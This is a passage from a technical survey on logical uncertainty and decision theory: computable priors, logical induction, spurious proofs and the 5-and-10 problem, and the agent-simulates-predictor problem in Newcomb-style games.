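Demski's 2012 prior does better because it favours short general claims. It builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and keeping each sentence unless it contradicts those already in the theory. The process goes on forever, and the probability of a sentence is the probability that it eventually gets into the theory. If "Omega is right in every game" gets in early, all its instances eventually get in too. A theory can also contain 900 correct predictions because each one was drawn separately before its negation, but this is extremely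 unlikely. After 900 successes, theories in which some general rule implies these predictions therefore have most of the probability, and the agent expects Omega to be right again. Even so, Demski notes, the probability of the general claim does not approach 1 as the agent sees more instances.

In its exact form, this prior is logically omniscient. A theorem never contradicts a consistent theory, so the process never rejects it and eventually draws it. The exact form also requires checking that each new sentence is consistent with the earlier ones, which no program can always decide. Demski's approximation generates many random theories, spends a limited time t looking for contradictions in each, and drops the latest sentence when it finds one. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, it counts how often A comes up before its negation. As t increases, the estimate converges on the exact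 value. At any given t, the procedure treats a theorem whose proof takes too long to find like an unprovable statement, with a probability that depends on how well it fits the evidence. This gives certainty about theorems with short proofs, provided the search finds those proofs, and uncertainty about theorems with long ones.

Later versions draw programs instead of single sentences. Appel explains in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* that such a prior can come to trust a program. If the program prints a long series of sentences and the agent confirms many of them, the agent should become more confident in the ones it hasn't checked. Appel proposes keeping a pool of small programs, each of which accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit, and discarding any that reject sentences already known to be true. Appel conjectures that this method would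 learn every pattern that such a program can test, but gives only an informal argument. Appel also argues against requiring full consistency even in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", because a sentence made from thousands of these can be a puzzle that nobody can solve in practice, and people are reasonably unsure of the answer.

### Why some theorems have to be left out

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no prior that runs on a computer can follow all the axioms and contain every theorem of PA. The paper examines the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demand that a logic of induction should have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine could use.

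Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can compute such a prior to arbitrary precision. If a program could, it could also go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time and accept either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that it could show to have positive probability together with everything accepted so far. By the third of Yuan's axioms, at least one of the two always does. The accepted sentences would include every theorem of PA, never contradict one another, and settle every question in the language of arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, no program can generate such a set.

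Mercier and colleagues also construct the best available substitute. They extend PA one sentence at a time to a complete theory, do this from several starting points and take a weighted average of the results. A program can produce estimates that converge on these probabilities, but it can't determine at any stage how close its estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues therefore regard the prior as useless for finite reasoners. Giving probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, not just to the theorems, is even worse, because no formula of arithmetic can then define the probabilities.

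An agent that runs on a computer must therefore lack some theorems or violate the axioms. The designer can still choose which theorems it lacks, and that choice can be worth $490 to an agent facing Omega.

### Logical induction

The priors above stay fixed once the designer has chosen a limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner whose probabilities change from day to day as it thinks. Proof-searching agents can only separate statements they have proved within their budget from those they haven't, and they have no way to judge how likely the unproved ones are. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces logical induction as one answer to this problem.

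The method treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A slow deductive process outputs theorems, while traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices using strategies computable in polynomial time (roughly, in a reasonable time as n grows). The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. This is a weaker form of the betting argument for the probability axioms, in which the bookmaker can use any theorem, because traders here can use only what they can work out efficiently.

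To meet the criterion, the algorithm combines all the traders into one giant weighted trader and looks for prices at which it would neither buy nor sell. A trader who bought whenever a price was below 60 cents and sold whenever it was at or above 60 cents would leave no such price. The rules therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so this one would have to buy gradually less as the price neared 60 cents. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist. If the giant trader never trades, it makes no profit, and the construction ensures that none of its members could have exploited the market either.

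Garrabrant and colleagues show that, among many other properties, a reasoner meeting this criterion learns to believe theorems before it has proofs of them. Consider a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down quickly, but whose proofs get longer and longer. Suppose the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the deductive process to prove the theorem, collect $1 and then buy another. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than 90 cents, so its profits would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. The same argument works for any price below $1, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ appears only a billion days later.

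If the prices of two incompatible statements kept adding up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. So the reasoner learns that "the program prints 0" and "the program prints 1" exclude each other before it knows what the program prints. By a similar argument, if the late digits of π have no pattern that an efficient program can use, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

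Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and their algorithm, logical induction, has 12 of them. One of the others, that belief in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances, is impossible to combine with those 12. Another is giving sensible answers about impossible situations, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. This property matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, but Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is unclear whether logical induction helps with it. They also call the algorithm impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about. Its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so the probability it assigns to a particular sentence on a particular day can be badly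 wrong.

An agent facing Omega only once can therefore conclude little from the criterion. The criterion implies more about a long series of half-or-all games, and some of what it implies is bad for the agent. Suppose the agent takes all in every game, so that Omega never fills the box. The statements "Box n is not full" then form a sequence of theorems of the kind described above, and their prices approach $1. The agent becomes nearly certain of the prediction from the pattern alone, even without a proof for game n.

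Near-certainty would leave the agent's influence intact if the agent were sure of the link between its choice and the box's contents. But its conditional probability of a full box given "half" is the price of "full and half" divided by the price of "half". If the agent never takes half, shares in both become worthless and both prices approach zero, so their ratio can be almost anything. A trader who knows that Omega would have filled the box for an agent that took half cannot profit from this, because a bet on what happens if the agent takes half pays out only if the agent does.

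## If the agent knows the prediction, does it also know its own action?

In the discussion of Demski's *Policy Alignment* (originally titled *Policy Approval*), a reader thought that an AI that knows Omega's prediction must also know its own action. Omega's output depends on the AI's policy, so a proof of what Omega does also determines what the AI does, and the AI has nothing left to consider. Demski replied that the AI may not recognise this, especially if Omega uses a different axiom system. The AI can then know the prediction without knowing what it will do, but he added that its probability distribution can no longer treat the two as correlated.

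An agent that knows the prediction can deduce its own action if its prior also contains the link, which is the statement that the prediction and the action match. It cannot deduce the action from the prediction alone.

### Knowing the prediction without the link

Suppose Omega searches for proofs in ZFC about the AI's code, finds a proof that the AI takes all, and puts $10 in the box. The AI reasons in PA, where it can verify that Omega finds this proof, because Omega's search halts. But to conclude that it will take all, the AI also has to trust a proof in ZFC, and PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

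PA can prove the slightly weaker claim that if ZFC is consistent, the AI takes all. If the AI took half, a record of its run would be a proof in PA, and therefore in ZFC, that it does so. ZFC would then prove both that the AI takes half and that it takes all, so it would be inconsistent. An AI that follows this argument cannot give taking half a higher probability than it gives to ZFC being inconsistent. If it is 99.9% sure that ZFC is consistent, it must be at least 99.9% sure that it will take all.

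A similar limit applies however the AI learned the prediction. If it is certain that Omega predicted "all", then Omega is wrong exactly when the AI takes half, so

P(Omega is wrong) = P(half)

An AI that thinks it is equally likely to take half or all must also think there is a 50% chance that Omega is wrong. If it is 99% sure that Omega is right, it must be 99% sure that it will take all. Demski's reply therefore describes a possible AI, but this AI can be very unsure of its action only if it is equally unsure that Omega is right.

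Either way, the agent is certain that the box holds $10, so its choice no longer has any influence over the contents. It takes all, and by acting it learns the action that the reader said it could have deduced.

### Knowing both

An AI whose prior contains both "the box is not full" and "the AI takes half if and only if the box is full" can deduce that it takes all. Taking half then has probability 0, so the expected value of taking half is undefined.

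An agent that compares actions by proving statements about them has a different problem. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the AI takes all, every statement that begins "if the AI takes half" is true. The AI can prove that taking half yields $500, because the link implies that the box would be full. It can also prove that taking half yields $5, because the box is not full, or that it yields $1 million. The value the AI assigns to taking half depends on which proof it uses.

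The forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an early agent of this type. The world is a program that runs the agent's program and returns a payoff, and the agent can read both programs. The agent searches all proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u", and takes the action with the largest u it finds. In Newcomb's problem, short proofs from the world's code alone show that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

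The agent's world is deterministic and two-boxing is logically impossible for it, but it never discovers this. If it derived a contradiction from "the agent two-boxes", it could also prove that two-boxing yields some enormous sum, and it would two-box to get it. The premise would then be true, and the formal system would be inconsistent. This argument assumes that the agent searches long enough to find the proof of the enormous sum, so it fails for an agent that stops at the first payoff it finds for each action.

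A reader of the post showed that beliefs about such statements can be accurate and still misleading. In the reader's example, action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An agent is almost certain that "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5". It takes action 2, so both statements are true.

### The 5-and-10 problem

In the standard example of this failure, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how an agent that reasons correctly can end up with the $5. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, it asks about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves to follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

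The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which applies to any sentence φ:

If PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves, even though the statement only expresses trust in PA's own proofs. If φ is "0 = 1", the statement amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore can't prove its own consistency unless it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

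Löb's theorem requires PA to prove the implication, not just for it to be true. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* sets a puzzle in which the reader ignores this difference and "proves" that every statement without a proof is true, including 2 = 1.

Now suppose the agent asks about $0 first when it considers taking the $10, and about $5 first when it considers taking the $5.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10.
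2. Then PA also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", because a false premise implies anything.
3. The agent asks about this statement first, so it records $0 for the $10. It records $5 for the $5.
4. It therefore takes the $5, which means that it does not take the $10.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take the $10".
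6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. Steps 2 to 4 now apply without the supposition, and the agent takes the $5.

The proof in step 2 is called spurious. It is valid, but its conclusion is true only because the agent never takes the $10. The agent refuses the $10 because of the proof, so the proof is self-fulfilling.

Knowing one's own action isn't always harmful. In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski considers someone who knows that they will take the $10. They might have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. These beliefs do no harm, since the person gets the $10 anyway. An agent is harmed when it knows that it will take the $5 and has absurd beliefs about taking the $10.

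### The same loop in the half-or-all box

The result applies to Demski's box, which Benson-Tilsen does not discuss. Assume that Omega is a perfect predictor and that PA proves the link, so taking half provably yields $500 and taking all provably yields $10. Suppose the agent asks about $5 first when it considers taking half, and about $10 first when it considers taking all.

Suppose PA proves that the box is not full. It then proves that taking half yields $5, so the agent records $5 for half and $10 for all. The agent therefore takes all, Omega predicts this, and the box is not full. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the box is not full, so the agent takes all and gets $10. Demski assumed that a proof of Omega's output exists, and here the agent's search procedure guarantees one. The prior contains both the prediction and the link, and nothing in it is false.

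If the same agent asked about $500 first when considering half, it would find the proof that follows from the link, take half and leave with $500. Changing the order of its questions would therefore gain it $490, even though Omega's program and PA are the same in both cases.

An agent can also meet a spurious proof without an oracle. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program, the supplier. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks each proof and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. The supplier looks only for a proof of the statement X, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5". If X is provable, the supplier finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. PA can prove this implication,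 so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and the agent gets 5. Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on these agents, commented that the supplier differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs.

This supplier is malicious, but cousin_it worries more about accidents. Suppose the program computes something long and complicated before it pays the 10. The natural proof that the other action is better must then include reasoning about that computation, which makes it long. The spurious proof doesn't need that reasoning, so it stays short. An agent that looks at short proofs first, which seems a sensible way to save time, may find the spurious proof before the natural one.

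### Three repairs

A search for proofs needs a stopping point, but *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Slepnev, objects that any fixed limit is an arbitrary number unrelated to the problem. A search with no limit may reach a spurious proof first. A halting oracle removes the need for a limit because it answers every question about provability at once. It doesn't remove spurious proofs, since the agent that took the $5 had an oracle. It even makes them more of a problem, because step 3 of the argument requires the agent to find a proof whenever one exists. No computer can have such an oracle, so the model defines good choice but can't be used as a design for a real agent.

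Slepnev's agent combines the oracle with Nesov's chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take. If PA is sound, it then never proves that the agent avoids an action, so no spurious proof can start from such a theorem. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent can get the same effect by asking about the highest possible payoff first for every action. No other order guarantees the best result for an agent that knows only which actions and payoffs are possible. Soares and Fallenstein use this order in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, but point out that it protects the agent only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose the agent is looking for the best action for a program that always returns "low", where "high" pays 3, "medium" pays 2 and "low" pays 1. PA proves that the program never returns "medium",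 so it also proves that "medium" would pay 3. If the agent considers "medium" before "high", it concludes that "medium" is best.

As with Fallenstein's agent, if the agent follows this rule and draws the obvious conclusion from the prediction and the link, a sound prior cannot contain both. The agent would take half, making one of them false. The rule therefore answers the reader's objection, because the agent always has something left to decide. It does not answer Demski's objection, because a prior can still contain the prediction without the link, and an agent with that prior takes all.

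Whether the agent draws the obvious conclusion matters in practice. Garrabrant warns that the rule was designed for systems that prove every consequence of what they prove. A program that finds theorems in a haphazard order might fail to prove "I take the $5" and still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The longer statement would not trigger the rule, but it is enough to complete the loop in Löb's theorem.

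An agent without an oracle can use a limited form of the rule. It finds one proof about the payoff of each action, notes the length L of the longest, and looks for proofs shorter than 10^L that it will not take some action. If one of the payoff proofs is spurious, the natural proof about the same action is usually short enough that the two combine into a proof that the agent will not take that action, and the rule applies. This fails when the natural proof is far longer than the spurious one, which is the kind of accident that cousin_it describes.

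Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying even where it works, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that can rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule also carries over poorly to some probabilistic systems, where an action the agent won't take may get an infinitesimal probability, above 0 but smaller than any positive real number. Benson-Tilsen takes the result as slight evidence that a logically omniscient agent must limit its self-knowledge in this way, and as a reason to develop theories of logical uncertainty.

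A reader of cousin_it's post proposed making the agent sometimes act at random, so that it can never prove that it avoids an action. cousin_it replied that in Newcomb's problem the agent's program runs twice, once in Omega's prediction and once in the actual choice. If each run has its own source of randomness, one-boxing at random is no evidence that Omega predicted one-boxing, and the agent reasons like a causal decision theorist. If the two runs share a source, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which is part of what the agent was supposed to work out.

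In the half-or-all box, what the AI learns depends on whether Omega can foresee its random choices. Suppose the AI takes half at random once in a thousand games and takes all otherwise. If Omega cannot foresee the random choices, it predicts "all" every time, so the AI gets $5 whenever it takes half and learns that taking half is a mistake. If Omega can foresee them, it fills the box in exactly those games, and the AI learns that taking half is worth $500.

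Garrabrant raises two more difficulties. First, an agent that really explores will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off, while an agent that is merely unsure whether it will explore has no justification for its uncertainty. Second, randomness doesn't break the Löbian loop if the loop can run through another agent. In Garrabrant's example, the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the $10. It can prove that its expected payoff is 5 + 5p, because the twins always act alike. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes its expected payoff 5 − 5p. If it takes the $5 by default when its proofs conflict, both twins take the $5 and the second proof is correct. The reader who had suggested the scheme replied that neither proof would work if each twin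 had a separate random bit.

### Can an agent have probabilities for its own actions?

The equation P(Omega is wrong) = P(half) assumes that the AI has a probability for its own action while it is still deciding. Some philosophers deny that a rational agent can have one. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of decision should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts. One way to measure a person's probability for an event is to see what odds they accept on it. But someone who bets on their own action can win by performing it, so the odds they accept show what they are willing to do for the money and reveal little about what they expected to do. Spohn also thought that an agent's probabilities for its own acts play no part in its choice.

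Isaac Levi summed up his version of the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If an agent is certain that they will choose rationally and knows which option is rational, they must also be certain that they will not take any of the others. For Levi, an option that the agent is certain not to take is no longer an option, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He concluded that deliberating agents should not predict their own choices. The reader of Demski's post, who thought that the proof left the AI with nothing to consider, made a similar argument.

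Alan Hájek defends the opposite view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He argues that a bet that changes what the agent will do is a poor way to measure the agent's probability, but that this is no reason to think the agent lacks one. People also seem to have probabilities for their own actions. Someone deciding whether to have another drink may think it quite likely that they will, and that can be relevant to the decision.

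The dispute matters because evidential decision theory calculates P(e | a) by dividing by P(a). If Spohn and Levi are right, the AI cannot do this for any action, and it would need some other way to judge what each action indicates about Omega.

Fallenstein's construction gives some support to Hájek. Its agent assigns a positive probability to each of its policies and uses these probabilities to choose, without contradiction. Spohn and Levi could reply that these numbers are not beliefs in their sense. Even so, Levi's argument closely resembles the 5-and-10 problem. In both, the agent deduces from its own decision procedure that it will not take some option, and then cannot evaluate that option properly. Levi avoids this by having the agent make no prediction about its own action, while the chicken rule only keeps the agent from being certain about it.

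Nesov made a related point in the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's post. Another reader had suggested that an agent which sees that its algorithm takes the $10 should stop there. Nesov answered that a designer can write an algorithm to respond in any way to a prediction of its own output. If the algorithm always does the opposite of what is predicted, nobody can show it a correct prediction. The agent's decision procedure therefore includes what it would do on learning its action, even if it never learns it.

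### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Recent work on self-prediction starts from learning instead of proof. Its usual reference point is AIXI, an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the environment. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant called Self-AIXI and proves that it converges to AIXI. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions from its past ones and takes the action that looks best if those predictions are right. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves without special assumptions that Self-AIXI gets arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run.

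Cole Wyeth and Hutter compare such agents in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Wyeth could not find a solid proof of the common claim that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent, and the paper derives results on both sides. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of another variant, reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it may answer at random where any definite answer would make itself false. With this oracle, the agent can compute the conditional probabilities of its own actions directly. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, although the agent still has unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI, by contrast, is uncertain of its own policy as well as its environment.

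Agents that predict one another need priors that allow for agents like themselves. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what is true, including how the other agents behave. *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth Problem* introduces a 2025 paper by Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, which makes earlier results of this kind more rigorous and applies them to Self-AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that its embedded agents also have a grain of truth, and that their beliefs stay consistent when they predict each other.

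The same paper suggests how an agent could come to believe the link without proving it. A universe that contains several similar agents has a shorter description than one in which each agent is different, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it a higher probability. So if Omega predicts the agent by running a copy of it, the hypothesis that both run the same program would start with a higher probability than the hypothesis that two different programs happen to agree.

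A grain of truth guarantees less about actions the agent does not take. If the agent takes all in every game, its prior must give positive probability to a universe in which it takes all and finds $10. This condition alone does not limit what the agent expects to find if it takes half, and because it never takes half, it gets no evidence that could correct a mistake.

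## Why can an agent with more computing power do worse against a predictor?

Demski's AI loses money because its database contains a theorem about Omega. An agent that starts without the theorem can end up in the same position if its computer is fast enough to run Omega's program and read off the prediction. In April 2010, Gary Drescher turned this into a separate problem called "agent simulates predictor", which he distilled from Prisoner's Dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had been discussing. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, published it with a formal version in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

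### Drescher's problem

The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate Omega in full. Omega has far less and cannot simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power.

The agent runs Omega's program before it chooses. The program's output then has probability 1, whichever action the agent conditions on. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent two-boxes. Omega can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, since the agent two-boxes whichever prediction the program prints. Omega therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

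Now suppose the agent has a slower computer and cannot finish the simulation. It stays uncertain about the prediction, and if it expects Omega to be right, it one-boxes. If Omega foresees this, it fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000.

One reader of Slepnev's post thought the problem contradicts itself. When we work out what Omega does, we assume that it foresees the agent's choice, but when we work out what the agent does, we treat Omega's output as the same whatever the agent chooses. Slepnev replied that Omega predicts correctly. The simulation shows that Omega predicts two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes. The two assumptions would conflict only if the agent one-boxed, which it doesn't do.

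Another reader asked why a UDT agent would not one-box anyway, because running Omega's program is much like looking into a transparent box, and what a UDT agent sees in such a box does not change its policy. Slepnev answered that the UDT agents people had written down so far choose by searching for proofs, and would find no proof that one-boxing leads Omega to predict one-boxing. Such a proof would have to show that the agent reaches its decision using only a small part of its computing power, so that Omega has enough power to predict it. While the agent is searching, it does not know that it will stop so early.

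### Exchanging the formal systems

In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire, who posts as orthonormal, worked out two arrangements in which the agent and Omega can predict each other. In each arrangement, either the agent or Omega relies on stronger axioms, and the other relies on searching through more proofs. The agent gets $1,000,000 in one arrangement and $1,000 in the other.

Both results use a lemma about programs that are certain to halt. Suppose a program always returns either 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that it does so within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

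The program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that the program returns 1.

"Short" here means a length of about log N, which is roughly the number of digits in N. A trillion, for example, has 13 digits.

The program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves this, the program returns 1, because PA's theorems about numbers are true, which ZFC can prove. Conversely, if the program returns 1, PA can prove it with a record of every stage of the run. A reader noted that this PA proof is even longer than N symbols, since each of the N stages includes the contents of the program's memory, which may take up to N symbols. The ZFC proof stays short because it only has to show that every run of N steps has such a record, without writing the record out.

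The rules are the same in both arrangements. Omega looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or that it two-boxes, and it fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that one yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and if it finds none, it two-boxes. (Starting with the highest payoff is the order that protects an agent from spurious proofs about its own actions.)

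| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs |
| Omega searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length |
| The agent takes | The opaque box | Both boxes |
| The agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Here is why the agent that reasons in ZFC one-boxes, provided that its length limit is large enough and ZFC is consistent.

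1. The agent's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC proves, within the agent's limit, that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. Omega fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. ZFC therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000.
3. The agent looks for $1,001,000 first. If it found a proof that two-boxing yields this sum, it would two-box, and ZFC would then prove both that it gets $1,001,000 and that it gets $1,000. Since ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof. The same argument excludes a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, or that two-boxing yields $1,000,000.
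4. The agent then looks for $1,000,000, finds the proof in step 2 and one-boxes.
5. PA can write out the agent's finite run, so Omega finds a proof that the agent one-boxes and fills the box.

With the systems exchanged, the agent reasons in PA and Omega in ZFC.

1. Omega's search is now the finite one, so the lemma applies to Omega. ZFC proves that Omega fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does, and likewise for leaving the box empty.
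2. Suppose Omega fills the box. Then PA proves that the box is full, so it also proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for this sum first, and it two-boxes. It cannot one-box on the strength of a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, because it would then get $1,000,000 and PA would have proved something false.
3. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. Then PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent cannot have acted on a proof of some higher payoff, because no action would pay it. So the agent gets as far as $1,000, which only two-boxing yields, and it two-boxes.
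4. The agent two-boxes on either supposition. ZFC can carry out this argument within Omega's limit, so Omega finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

Slepnev pointed out that this second arrangement closely resembles his own formal version from 2011, and LaVictoire agreed.

The winning agent knows the link between its action and the prediction, and chooses without first working out the prediction. The losing agent can prove what Omega predicts but cannot prove the link, because that would require trusting proofs in ZFC. The same argument applies to Demski's half-or-all box, where taking all pays twice as much whatever the box contains, so an agent searching for proofs in PA takes all and gets $10. Demski assumed an AI that has a proof of Omega's output but did not construct such an AI. LaVictoire's second arrangement is an example, although its agent finds the proof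 by an unlimited search and the proof need not be short.

The limit on proof length is not essential. Jessica Taylor thought of a version without one, which LaVictoire wrote up in *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* (2015). It replaces the unlimited search in PA with a stronger system, which adds to PA every true statement of the form "every number n has property F", where a finite calculation can check F for any particular n. One such statement is that PA is consistent, which means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. No program can list all these truths, so the system needs an oracle. ZFC still proves that the system is sound, and a similar lemma holds for any statement built from such claims with "and", "or" and "not". If a claim about every n is true, it is an axiom, and if it is false, the system can check a counterexample. The agent wins and loses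 in the same two arrangements as before.

### Could the losing agent trust the predictor?

A reader of LaVictoire's post observed that PA, the losing agent's formal system, cannot prove that Omega's system is consistent. PA therefore cannot rule out that Omega is proving nonsense, so one could argue that the agent is right to two-box. The reader was still worried that PA proves "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $0" but not "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000". Both statements are vacuously true, because the agent never one-boxes. If PA proved both or neither, the agent would have no reason to prefer one estimate of one-boxing to the other, but it has only the unfavourable one.

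Giving the agent an axiom that Omega's system is consistent would not fix this. A reader of *Example decision theory problem* called the predictor's position an unfair "epistemic advantage", because the agent could not also have the same advantage without making both systems inconsistent.

If two systems S and T both include PA and each proves the other consistent, then both are inconsistent. The first part of the argument can be carried out within T. If T were inconsistent, some finite proof in T would end in a contradiction. S could verify that proof, so S would prove that T is inconsistent. Since S also proves that T is consistent, S would be inconsistent too. But T proves that S is consistent, so T also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is therefore inconsistent. The same argument applies to S.

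So if both systems are consistent, at most one party can prove that the other's system is consistent. The reader added that if neither party could prove this, Omega would find no proof of the agent's action. A predictor that works by proof therefore needs axioms that the agent lacks if it is to reliably predict an agent with more computing power.

An agent that uses probabilities could be nearly sure, without a proof, that ZFC is consistent. But once it has simulated Omega, it can infer from this only that it will probably two-box, like the AI that knows the prediction but not the link.

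### Is the problem fair?

Vladimir Nesov did not think the problem showed a fault in UDT. He argued that Omega is in effect a rock, because its output does not depend on the agent's decision. The problem's wording makes it a "two-boxing rock" rather than a "one-boxing rock", so the agent faces an empty box and can get at most $1,000. In his view, an agent that finds a full box faces a different decision problem, so its better result has no bearing on what the first agent should do.

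Drescher agreed that Omega's output doesn't depend on the agent in the sense of "depend" that UDT uses. But he wanted to ask whether this is the right sense for making decisions, and he thought UDT's own answer could not settle that question. Slepnev sided with Drescher because a person like himself could win in this situation and a UDT agent could not.

Wei Dai answered Nesov thirteen years later, when he wanted to cite the problem as still open. Dai wrote that Omega, unlike a rock, reasons about how the agent works. Omega knows that the agent uses a form of UDT that is not updateless about logical facts. Given enough computing power, such an agent will inevitably simulate Omega, update on the result, and then prefer two-boxing whatever the result is, so Omega predicts two-boxing.

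LaVictoire's second arrangement supports Dai here. It replaces the agent with a program that only prints "one-box". ZFC has a very short proof of what this program does, so the same Omega fills the box, and the program gets $1,000,000. Omega's output therefore depends on which program it faces, whereas a rock would not respond to the change. The agent that simulates Omega gives this dependence no weight. A designer deciding which program to send would have good reason to send the trivial one, but Nesov disputed whether this is any guide for an agent that already exists and is working out what to do.

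Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies learning agents, also doubts that the problem is fair. She once joked that a predictor could be the single line "return DEFECT", followed by a comment that it defects only because it knows the other player will. She meant that a weak enough predictor doesn't predict at all, and that it is unclear how weak a predictor must be before the problem becomes absurd. Demski accepted that some predictors must be too weak for an agent to care about. The one-line program returns the same output for every opponent, so it fails the test that LaVictoire's Omega passes.

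Chris Leong bases his objection on a common standard of fairness, under which the payoffs may depend on what the agent decides but not on how it decides. A problem that rewards only agents that decide by picking the alphabetically first option is unfair by this standard, because an agent that made the same choice for another reason would get nothing. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2018), Leong accepts that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoffs depend only on the choice. In Drescher's problem, however, Omega can reliably predict only agents with simple enough algorithms and may be wrong about the others, so the payoffs can also depend on the algorithm. With LaVictoire's Omega, for example, an agent that one-boxes after a calculation too complex for Omega to prove anything about would find the box empty, while the program that just prints "one-box" gets $1,000,000.

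In one reply to Leong, Omega is a logical inductor that plays a long series of these games with the agent. In each game, both have enough computing power to know everything that happened in the earlier ones. Because a logical inductor learns patterns, Omega will eventually learn to predict any policy the agent keeps following, whatever source code produces it. The payoffs then depend only on the policy, and the problem meets Leong's standard in the long run, though not in the early games.

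Nesov later came to prefer a version of the problem in which the agent can simulate Omega but doesn't have to, and is free to use the result however it likes. Whether Omega can foresee the agent's choice, and whether the agent learns the prediction, then depends partly on how each of them behaves. Omega is no longer like a rock in this version, because an agent that chooses not to simulate it can stay predictable.

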